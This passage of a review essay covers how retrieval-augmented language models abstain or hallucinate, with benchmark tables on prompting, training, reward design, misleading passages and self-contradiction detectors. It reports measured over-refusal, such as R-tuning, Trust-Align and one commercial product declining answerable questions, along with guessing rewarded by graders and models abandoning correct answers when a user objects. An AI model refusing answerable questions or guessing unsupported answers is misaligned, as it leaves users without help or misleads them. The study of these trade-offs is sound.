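Most benchmarks set $k$ to zero, so the threshold is also zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right. A model that signals its uncertainty accurately and never hallucinates will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

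The proof doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its answers, so it also covers retrieval systems. When the search fails to produce a confident answer, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the rule above with $t=k/(k+1)$. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They want these targets added to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would do little against the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty isn't stated, its size can determine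 whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher, whereas a model given the target could adjust to it. They don't test whether current models can do so.

### Instructions, examples and self-evaluation

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. Xie and colleagues tested three prompts on six models with search. In the first they told the model that abstaining is a valid response, in the second they gave examples of appropriate abstention, and in the third they asked the model to assess whether the question was answerable before answering. They also tried adding documents that describe questions as unanswerable to the store.

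| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Self-evaluation | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Each prompt raised abstention by 10 to 13 percentage points and lowered accuracy by less than 2. The prompts also made correct responses cheaper, mainly because the models used fewer tokens per question.

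This looks like a bargain, but half of the test questions were unanswerable, and most systems probably receive far fewer of those. The examples cost 1.8 points on answerable questions and saved 13.2 on unanswerable ones. If the lost correct answers all became abstentions, and a share $u$ of users' questions is unanswerable, the examples pay when

$$13.2\,k\,u>1.8\,(1-u)$$

More than 12% of the questions would have to be unanswerable with $k=1$, but just over 3% would be enough with $k=4$. Both shares would have to be higher if some of the lost answers became wrong answers instead.

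Individual models differed widely from these averages. The instruction raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's abstention rate from 52.5% to 68.8% without lowering its accuracy, but it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points. Self-evaluation worked much better for Llama, raising its abstention rate by 15.4 points without lowering its accuracy. So a prompt can improve the trade-off for a particular model, but a builder has to test to find out which prompt does so.

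Prompts designed to improve accuracy can also sharply reduce abstention. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested SuRe, which summarises the retrieved passages around candidate answers. On HotpotQA, SuRe raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy on answerable questions from 68.9% to 84.1%. But when the retriever had missed the evidence, the model's refusal rate fell from 76.0% to 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to SuRe's built-in assumption that the passages are sufficient.

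### Combining confidence with a sufficiency rating

A system can also let the model answer as usual and then decide whether to show the answer, which Joren and colleagues call selective generation. Withholding every answer based on insufficient text would discard many correct ones, so they combined the model's confidence with a rating of whether the retrieved text was sufficient.

For open-weight models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether its answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked once for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities. A separate model with 24 billion weights, FLAMe, rated the context as sufficient or not. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the two signals into one estimate. In terms of the probability that the answer is right,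 it has the form

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2s)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $s$ is 1 if FLAMe rates the context sufficient and 0 if not, and the $\beta$s are regression weights fitted on questions with known answers. The system answers if $\hat p$ is above a threshold, which a builder can set at $k/(k+1)$ if the estimate is accurate.

Joren and colleagues varied the threshold and compared systems at the same coverage, the share of questions a system attempts, so gains couldn't come from declining more questions. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, adding the sufficiency rating to confidence raised accuracy on attempted questions by 2 to 10%. The largest gains, above 10%, came from Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions.

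The regression gave the rating a weight of zero for Gemma on MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma got so few of these questions right (18.4%) that its confidence already predicted most of its errors. FLAMe's ratings may also have been poor on this set. FLAMe can take only 1,600 tokens at a time, so the researchers split the context into chunks and counted the whole context as sufficient if any one chunk was. MuSiQue's questions need facts from several snippets, which may fall into different chunks.

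### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Running a 24-billion-weight rater alongside a small model is wasteful, so Joren and colleagues also tried to train the small models themselves to abstain. They trained each model on 2,000 questions with retrieved text in three ways. One version used only correct answers. The others replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the context was insufficient. These are the results on MuSiQue, all with retrieval:

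| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| Correct answers only | 29.2% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| "I don't know" at random | 26.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| "I don't know" where insufficient | 25.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no further training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
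| "I don't know" at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" where insufficient | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

All three kinds of training made the models abstain less, and the "I don't know" examples only made the drop smaller. For Llama, the version that targeted insufficient context raised correct answers by 5.4 points and wrong answers by 9.4, so it is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

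This may be because too few training answers were replaced. About 55% of MuSiQue's questions have insufficient context, so if the training questions were similar, replacing 20% of all answers covered little more than a third of the insufficient cases. The remaining cases still taught the model to give an answer that the text didn't support.

Zhou and colleagues chose the training targets more carefully. R-tuning, a version of refusal tuning, trains a model to decline the questions it gets wrong from memory, without showing it any passages. In-context fine-tuning includes passages in the training examples. In one variant, all the passages are irrelevant, and the model learns to decline unless it already knows the answer. In another, relevant and irrelevant passages appear together, and the model learns to answer every question. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, calculated from the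 reported precision and refusal rates.

| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: correct / wrong / declined | One relevant, nine irrelevant: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% / 53% / 36% | 86% / 14% / 0% |
| R-tuning | 8% / 20% / 72% | 79% / 14% / 7% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 33% / 24% / 42% | 64% / 13% / 23% |
| In-context, mixed passages | 43% / 57% / 0% | 82% / 18% / 0% |

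When all the passages were irrelevant, R-tuning avoided many wrong answers, but mostly by declining far more questions of every kind. Its over-refusal rate rose from 36% to 68%. Training with irrelevant passages worked much better. It tripled the correct answers, more than halved the wrong ones and lowered over-refusal to 27%. But when a passage contained the answer, this model declined 23% of the questions, while the untrained model declined none and gave the most correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the trained models tended to refuse questions they couldn't answer from memory, even when a passage contained the answer.

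Which model is better therefore depends on the retriever. With $k=1$, the model trained on irrelevant passages scores higher than the one without that training if the retriever finds a useful passage for less than about 71% of the questions. With $k=4$, the threshold is about 88%. These estimates assume that every retrieval failure returns ten irrelevant passages, which is harsher than most real failures.

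Zhou and colleagues then added a two-step check. The system first judges whether the model knows the answer from memory, based on the model's uncertainty without the passages and how much the passages change it. It applies a threshold for refusing only if the model appears not to know. The researchers compared this check with a single uncertainty threshold, using ten irrelevant passages. For the model trained on irrelevant passages, over-refusal fell from 46% to 18%, and the share of responses that were either correct answers or appropriate refusals rose from 67% to 73%. But the check requires sampling many answers per question, both with and without the passages.

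Another approach, Trust-Align, trains models on a large set of preferences between responses so that they rely on trustworthy evidence. Thakur and colleagues tested it on DeclineCraft. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly 89.3% of the time after one retrieval, compared with 35.7% for its baseline, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Two other models trained to abstain, Trust-Align 7B and Abstain-R1 3B, also abstained more and attempted fewer questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that this training moved all three models along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering, because none clearly improved on the trade-off that ordinary models already achieved.

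### Rewarding the decision to answer

GRACE uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Zhao and colleagues built the training examples from the results of several retrievers. They made sure that half the examples included the annotated evidence among the passages, and in the other half they replaced it with distracting passages. The model therefore couldn't succeed by checking only whether the passages were on topic.

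The model has to choose between two forms of response. It can quote the key evidence and answer, or it can warn that the evidence is insufficient. After the warning it may still offer an answer from memory, so what GRACE counts as a refusal isn't always abstention in the strict sense. The program scores responses as follows:

- 0 if the response has the wrong format
- 0.5 if the format is right but the model chose the wrong form
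- 1.5 if the model correctly warns that the evidence is insufficient
- 1.5 plus a content score if the model correctly treats the evidence as sufficient

The content score measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the wording of the reference.

These rewards imply a threshold of their own. If the model thinks the evidence is sufficient with probability $q$ and expects a content score of $c$, answering earns $0.5+q(1+c)$ on average and warning earns $0.5+(1-q)$. Answering is better when

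$$q>\frac{1}{2+c}$$

With $c=1$ and $k=0.5$, the model should answer whenever it estimates a more than one-in-three chance that the evidence is sufficient. That threshold is lenient for a system meant to be careful, so someone building one for medicine or law would want to raise the reward for a correct warning.

Zhao and colleagues tested GRACE on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They called a question unanswerable if the retriever had missed the annotated evidence. For those questions, they counted any response without a warning as wrong, even if the answer was true. All the methods in the table use the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

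| Method | QASPER: answerable, correct | QASPER: unanswerable, refused | HotpotQA: answerable, correct | HotpotQA: unanswerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Supervised training | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

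ARENA also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward doesn't account for missing evidence. As Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts, the model answers well when the evidence is there and guesses when it isn't. A released ARENA model with 8 billion weights refused almost none of the unanswerable questions.

On HotpotQA, GRACE did better than plain prompting on both answerable and unanswerable questions. On QASPER, it lost 4.6 points on answerable questions and gained 32.7 on unanswerable ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were less consistent. GRACE lost almost nothing on QASPER's answerable questions and raised refusals on the unanswerable ones from 30.7% to 74.5%. But on HotpotQA, it cut refusals from 89.2% to 44.6% while raising accuracy on answerable questions from 27.4% to 88.9%, so it mostly made the model more willing to answer. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once,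 so some of these differences may be chance. The method also needs training data with the key evidence marked.

### Better judgement or more caution

Some methods improve the trade-off, at least on the questions used to test them. The most convincing are Joren and colleagues' combined signal, which made answers more accurate at the same coverage, and GRACE on Qwen3-4B. Zhou and colleagues' two-step check also looks promising, though its main test covered only irrelevant passages. All three methods rely on something besides the model's confidence, such as a second model's rating, the effect of the passages on uncertainty, or training to tell sufficient passages from similar but insufficient ones. R-tuning and Trust-Align seem mostly to make models refuse more often.

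None of the three has been tested on DeclineCraft's harder case, in which the fact is missing from both the store and the model. In that case, choosing a better general-purpose model seems to help more than training a small one to abstain. Gemma 4 31B had a correct abstention rate only 6 points below Trust-Align 3B's and attempted more than twice as many of the answerable questions.

### When a passage supports the wrong answer

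A system that can detect missing evidence may still rely on false evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with three open-weight models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. To create a misleading passage, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The model received this passage along with four others that were on topic but lacked the answer.

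The prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% on average when a passage was misleading, and as many as 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

Setiawan compared this prompt with four other policies. One gave no instruction about abstaining, and another had the model first reason about whether the passages were sufficient. In the conflict check, the model answered once from the passages and once from memory, and abstained if the answers differed and it was at least 50% confident in the one from memory. The entailment check used a separate small model to look for passages that contradicted the answer from memory.

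| Policy | Answered despite a misleading passage | Answered with good passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | baseline |
| Reasoning about sufficiency | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly under the plain instruction, with good passages, but declined under the given policy.

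Reasoning hardly helped because it addressed the wrong problem. A passage that names Anne Archer supports a plausible answer, so it is sufficient context by Joren and colleagues' definition, and a sufficiency rater would probably approve it. The two checks with a second pass do look for errors, but they use the model's memory as the standard. When memory is wrong and the passage is right, which is the case retrieval exists for, the conflict check discards the correction. That probably explains much of the very large loss it causes. Setiawan offers both checks as diagnostic tools, not as methods to deploy.

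The test is severe because the models could answer only 12% of these questions correctly from memory and no other passage contradicted the false one, so they often had nothing that could reveal the error. Setiawan also counts every answer as a failure, including the few correct ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how careful these models are than of what abstention can achieve. Abstention offers little protection when the store is wrong, and it would not prevent errors from the superseded handbook at Alice's company.

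### How commercial products behave

Builders who buy a finished product depend on the vendor's choices about abstention. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), Do Rosario, Younes and Pires compared three such products on 1,000 factual questions, asking each question three times. They gave every product the same documents, one from the web for each question. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and they used these to test whether a product would decline to answer. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

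| Product | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Unsupported questions answered | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 22.2% (12 of 54) | 6 |
| Google, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 98.1% (53 of 54) | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 6 |

The gap between Google's product and the others is too large to be chance, but 18 questions are too few to tell whether CustomGPT.ai or OpenAI did better. Asking each question three times gives 54 trials but no new questions, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow. Only the products from OpenAI and Google received an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. As Do Rosario and colleagues point out, this should have worked against their own product, CustomGPT.ai.

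Their scoring matters more. They deducted 4 points for each wrong answer ($k=4$) and also for each answer to an unsupported question, even a correct one, because the product was supposed to answer from its documents. Under this rule, OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Google's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767. If correct answers from memory count as correct, Google's score rises to about 0.85. Google's product would then score highest for any $k$ below about 2, and CustomGPT.ai's would overtake it only if $k$ reached roughly 14.

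CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of the questions, but only 1.8% lacked an answer in the store, so most of its refusals were for questions the store could answer. Google's product has the opposite weakness of answering from memory when its documents fall short. Testing on public trivia may understate this weakness, since the model already knew many of the answers. No model has a company's leave policy in memory, so a product that answered this way would have to invent one.

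## Self-contradictions that retrieval cannot check

The fourth premise is that comparing an answer with the retrieved text reveals any remaining error. Suppose that Alice's chatbot correctly tells her that she can take half days, and adds that the company introduced the rule in 2019. The retrieved policy gives no start date, so Alice can see that the date lacks support but not whether it is wrong. She asks again in a new conversation, and the chatbot gives 2021. She now knows that at least one of the dates is false, which she could not have learned from the stored documents.

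### What counts as a self-contradiction

The main study of such errors is by Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, which they presented at ICLR in 2024. They consider two sentences, $x$ and $x'$, that the same model generates from the same context $c$:

$$x\sim \text{LM}(\cdot\mid c),\qquad x'\sim \text{LM}(\cdot\mid c)$$

The pair is a self-contradiction if the two sentences are logically inconsistent. The shared context is meant to ensure that both describe the same subject, but two sentences about one subject can differ without conflicting. "Alice has ten days of leave left" and "Alice has eight days left" are both true if she took two days off in between. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, therefore sets stricter conditions. Both claims must concern the same object, under the same conditions,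 at the same time and by the same measure, and the response must not withdraw either.

Three other problems look similar:

| | What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | two statements from the model, given the same context | The chatbot dates the rule to 2019 in one reply and to 2021 in another. |
| Conflict between passages | two retrieved texts | The current handbook allows half days, and a superseded one doesn't. |
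| Conflict between passage and memory | a retrieved text and the model's parametric knowledge | The handbook allows half days, but the model learned that companies like this one don't. |
| Consistent error | nothing | The chatbot dates the rule to 2019 every time, but the company introduced it in 2020. |

A common classification described in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) includes another type of conflict, within a model's memory. It appears when a model gives different answers to the same question worded differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting information in the training data. Missing information can have the same effect, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

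A model that changes its answer when a user objects is inconsistent, but it does not contradict itself in the sense used here, because the objection is new context. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers fell from 131 to 49 after the user replied "You are wrong!"

### Why no document is needed

If two statements can't both be true, at least one of them is false:

$$\neg(x\wedge x')\;\Rightarrow\;\neg x\,\vee\,\neg x'$$

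Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, whatever the facts are, so a checker needs only the statements and enough understanding to see that they conflict. But *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) points out that a false statement can be internally coherent, so the absence of a contradiction does not show that the statements are true.

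The inference also doesn't show which statement is false. Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model from 2023, correctly wrote that the series *Black Mirror* started on Channel 4 in 2011. When asked again, it wrote that the series started on Netflix in 2011. A reader couldn't tell from these two sentences alone which one was true.

### Triggering, detecting and revising

A user normally sees only one version of each sentence, so a checker has to generate a second one to compare it with. Mündler and colleagues illustrate their method with ChatGPT's description of MIT professor William T. Freeman, which included the sentence "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."

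1. **Trigger.** A small program extracts the fact that Freeman was born at some time and place, and removes the time and place. ChatGPT receives the text before the sentence and an instruction to fill the gap. It writes that he was born in 1960.
2. **Detect.** A model receives both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other, and then concludes with yes or no. Here it concludes that they do.
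3. **Revise.** The model removes the conflicting information from the original sentence, which becomes "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

The system goes through the text three times and then deletes any sentence that still triggers a contradiction. Freeman's Wikipedia page gives his birth year as 1957, so both years ChatGPT gave were wrong. The revision removed the error but did not supply the correct year.

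For the main test, four models each wrote three descriptions of 30 subjects, and people checked the resulting pairs of sentences. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Sentences with a contradiction | Share of contradictions that online text couldn't settle | Sentences with an unsettled contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 4.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 6.2% |
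| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 5.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 4.7% |

The 17.7% figure is the share of ChatGPT's sentences that conflicted with an alternative the reader would never have seen, not with another sentence in the same description. The figure also depends on how the system asks for the alternative. A contradiction resulted for 5.1% of sentences when ChatGPT continued the text, 10.3% when it wrote questions about the sentence and then answered them, and 0.2% when it rephrased the original sentence.

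ChatGPT detected contradictions in its own text fairly well. Of the pairs it flagged, 84.2% were real contradictions (its precision), and it found 83.2% of all contradictions (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 83.7% on its own text and between 78.6% and 80.2% on other models' text. Weaker detectors missed far more, with Vicuna finding only a quarter of ChatGPT's contradictions. In one case, Vicuna failed to flag a conflict between a birth in Nebraska and a birth in California because both are US states. Text from stronger models was also harder to check, since GPT-4's pairs differed in subtler ways. GPT-4 found 82.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions but only 65.7% of its own.

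### What revision loses and what it costs

When ChatGPT revised the texts, the method removed 76% to 90% of the contradictions. Mündler and colleagues report that the revised texts had 95% to 101% as many informative sentences as the originals. But they count any sentence that triggers no contradiction as informative, so a vague sentence can count as much as a precise one.

The slides *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2024) show how much a text can lose in revision. Revision shortened ChatGPT's description of the Canadian historian Thomas Chapais from eleven sentences to six. The original named a village as his birthplace, the alternative named a different village, and the revision gives only Quebec. The revision also omits his career as a senator and judge. For *Black Mirror*, the revision removed the true statement that the series started on Channel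 4.

The check is also expensive. An average description took ChatGPT 259 tokens to write, while detection used 79 times as many and revision 90 times as many. At the time, this cost 4 or 5 cents per description. The cost grows with the square of the text's length, because every prompt repeats the text before the sentence being checked. At the current input price of Claude Fable 5.2, detection alone would cost at least 16 cents, compared with 11 cents for one search and five web pages.

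### How often both statements are false

Annotators labelled both statements false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. This figure is probably too high, because they labelled a statement false whenever they found no online text to support it. They would therefore normally have labelled both statements false when online text couldn't settle a contradiction.

If this happened in all the unsettled cases, those cases account for 35.2 of the 63.1 percentage points. The other 27.9 points then come from the 64.8% of contradictions that annotators could settle, so both statements were false in about 43% of those.

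The difference matters to anyone who deletes the original sentence whenever it triggers a contradiction. Let $b$ be the share of contradictions in which both statements are false. If the original and the alternative are otherwise equally likely to be the true one, the original is false with probability

$$b+\frac{1-b}{2}=\frac{1+b}{2}$$

That is about 82% with $b=0.631$ and 72% with $b=0.43$, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of deletions would remove a true statement.

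### The contradictions that online text couldn't settle

The 35.2% figure is the study's strongest evidence against the fourth premise. The annotators read the Wikipedia articles on everything the two sentences mentioned, then articles on related subjects, and used translated versions when those had more detail. If Wikipedia wasn't enough, they searched the web. A retriever that returns five passages would probably settle fewer contradictions than they did.

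However, the figure is based on few cases. ChatGPT wrote about 860 sentences on only 30 subjects. About 150 of the sentences led to a contradiction, and a little over 50 of those contradictions were unsettled. With a sample this small, the gap between ChatGPT's 35.2% and GPT-4's 27.5% could easily be chance. The annotators also ignored images and files, and a detail they couldn't find may be in a printed book.

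All 30 subjects came from Wikipedia-based sources. They range from Homer Simpson to the 1990–91 season of the Austrian Hockey League, and the researchers excluded subjects that the models refused to give useful information about. The result therefore concerns obscure details of documented subjects. For a subject without any documentation, the unsettled share should be higher, since there is less text to settle anything, but Mündler and colleagues didn't test this inference. Their second set of 100 subjects offers some indirect support, because the detector flagged more contradictions for less popular subjects. But these subjects also came from Wikipedia, and nobody checked the flagged pairs by hand.

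Some of the unsettled pairs may not be strict contradictions. The paper's one example is about Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg, a nineteenth-century German prince. Llama 2 wrote in one sentence that he was known for conservative views and support for the Austrian monarchy, and in the other that he was known for liberal policies and support for the arts. A person can hold conservative views and adopt liberal policies, especially at different times, so this pair would probably not meet the conditions for a contradiction in *Beyond Correctness*. If so, both sentences could be true. One example can't show how common such pairs are, but a search is unlikely to settle vague descriptions of character.

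### Unsupported and false are different findings

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) cites the 35.2% as the share of ChatGPT's contradictions that retrieval-based verification can't detect. That claim goes further than the original result. A strict comparison with the retrieved text would flag both dates Alice received, because the policy contains neither, but the comparison can't distinguish a false date from a true one that the policy omits.

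The fourth premise therefore holds in a weak form, at least for these errors. A careful reader can find the claims that lack support, and a cautious system could delete them all. But that would also remove true statements that the model made from memory, such as the correct answers that Lewis and colleagues' system gave when no retrieved document contained them. Resampling shows which unsupported claims change from one attempt to the next, which comparison with the retrieved documents can't show.

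### Contradictions that remain with retrieval

The models wrote the descriptions in the main test from memory, so that test couldn't measure how many contradictions a retrieval system would produce. To measure this, Mündler and colleagues ran a second test on 1,500 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. The models answered with and without Mallen and colleagues' popularity-based retrieval. ChatGPT looked for contradictions, and people checked every pair it flagged.

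| Model | Flagged without retrieval | Flagged with retrieval | Confirmed without retrieval | Confirmed with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.2% | 12.7% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 21.5% | 30.2% | 16.0% |

The confirmed shares are the flagged shares multiplied by the detector's precision. They are minimums, because the detector also misses some contradictions. Retrieval removed about 30% of ChatGPT's confirmed contradictions and nearly half of Llama 2's. Retrieving for every question might have removed more. The remaining contradictions often arose when the context was insufficient, because the passages were irrelevant or lacked the needed fact.

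These questions have known answers, so a better search could settle most of the remaining contradictions. The test shows that many contradictions remain after retrieval, but it doesn't show how many of them no document could settle.

A fall in contradictions may also overstate the improvement in accuracy. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) examined answers that retrieval had made worse. One measure it tested, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It should rise when a passage misleads a model, but it fell in all nine settings, in one case from 5.5 to 4.7, probably because a misleading passage gives the model one wrong answer to repeat. In Setiawan's test, a model that read the altered passage about Anne Archer could give her name every time without contradicting itself.

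### Comparing many samples

Other detectors use more than two versions. The best known is SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed for models that reveal nothing but their text. It samples $N$ further responses to the same prompt and scores sentence $i$ of the original by how many of them fail to support it:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

In the most accurate version, another model reads each sample and judges whether it supports the sentence. The score $x_i^n$ is 0 if the sample supports it, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the judgement is unclear. Versions that need less compute replace this model with a small classifier for contradictions, a question-answering system, a measure of similarity or a count of words. The word count is based on the assumption that a word found in few of the samples is probably wrong.

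Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style articles and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained errors. The table gives each method's average precision, which is higher when the method ranks the sentences it is looking for above the others. It also gives the correlation between the method's scores and people's scores for whole articles.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for whole articles |
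|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| 20 samples, word count | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| 20 samples, contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| 20 samples, judged by a model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| One reference paragraph, judged by a model | 93.6 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

In the last row, the judging model compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. One paragraph was as good as 20 samples for finding false sentences and clearly better for recognising true ones. A relevant document is therefore the better check, and sampling is most useful when no such document is available. Fewer than 20 samples may be enough, since the correlation was still 76.5 with four.

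More samples also cause more false alarms if one conflict is enough to reject a response. In *AutoHall*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2023) compared a response separately with each of 13 others and flagged it if any comparison found a conflict. If each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a conflict with a true response, and these errors are independent, this rule flags a true response 49% of the time.

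On two of the datasets, the rule judged ChatGPT's responses correctly 63 to 65% of the time, with F1 scores between 60% and 71%. Those F1 scores are much less impressive than they look, because half of the test responses were hallucinated and a detector that flagged every response would have scored 66.7%. Accuracy is a better guide here.

### Later detectors

Mündler and colleagues found that their contradiction check clearly outperformed SelfCheckGPT, but they compared it with three of the older versions, not the two strongest. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* obtained the opposite result when it tested both methods on the 2023 descriptions with newer detector models. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a false statement than to a true one. With Llama 3.1 8B as the detector, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.712 on ChatGPT's text and the contradiction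 check scored 0.625. This version of the check left out the description that precedes the sentence, which may have weakened it.

The paper proposes having the detector model write possible next sentences and using them as further clues. False sentences tend to lead to more false sentences, so an invented claim may become more obvious as the text continues. Adding these clues raised SelfCheckGPT's score to 0.749 and the contradiction check's to 0.692. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) instead refines sampling by checking single facts rather than whole sentences.

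Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, one of which contains answers written from retrieved text. These are the AUROC scores on that dataset:

| Model that wrote the answers | SelfCheckGPT with contradiction classifier | Perplexity | Best detector using internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
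| Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. It needs only one answer, yet it did at least as well as SelfCheckGPT with five extra samples. The detectors in the last column read the model's internal activations, which users of commercial models can't access. That column slightly overstates their performance because it shows the best of eight detectors for each model, chosen after the results were known. Li and colleagues also found that methods based on repeated sampling consistently required more computation than those that reuse a single answer. For answers based on retrieved text, resampling seems worthwhile mainly when a vendor provides no word probabilities.

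### Errors that a model repeats

All these methods miss an error that stays the same. Let $p$ be the probability that a new sample agrees with the original answer. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples disagrees is

$$1-p^n$$

| Probability of the same answer, $p$ | One new sample | 20 new samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 18% |
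| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so samples disagree with a true answer with $p=0.9$ just as often as with a false one with the same $p$. Sampling therefore detects false answers only to the extent that they vary more than true ones.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption. They called an error consistent if 15 new samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy separated varying errors from correct answers well, with AUROC scores between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On consistent errors, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse. *SAC3* (2023) had already reported low scores of 0.659 and 0.561 for plain self-checking on two sets of questions.

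Consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion weights. As the models grew, varying errors became much rarer, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A second model can help detect consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on Qwen's internal activations, then added signals from Llama as it processed the same answers. This raised the detector's AUROC on consistent trivia errors from 0.79 to 0.88, even though they had trained it on science questions.

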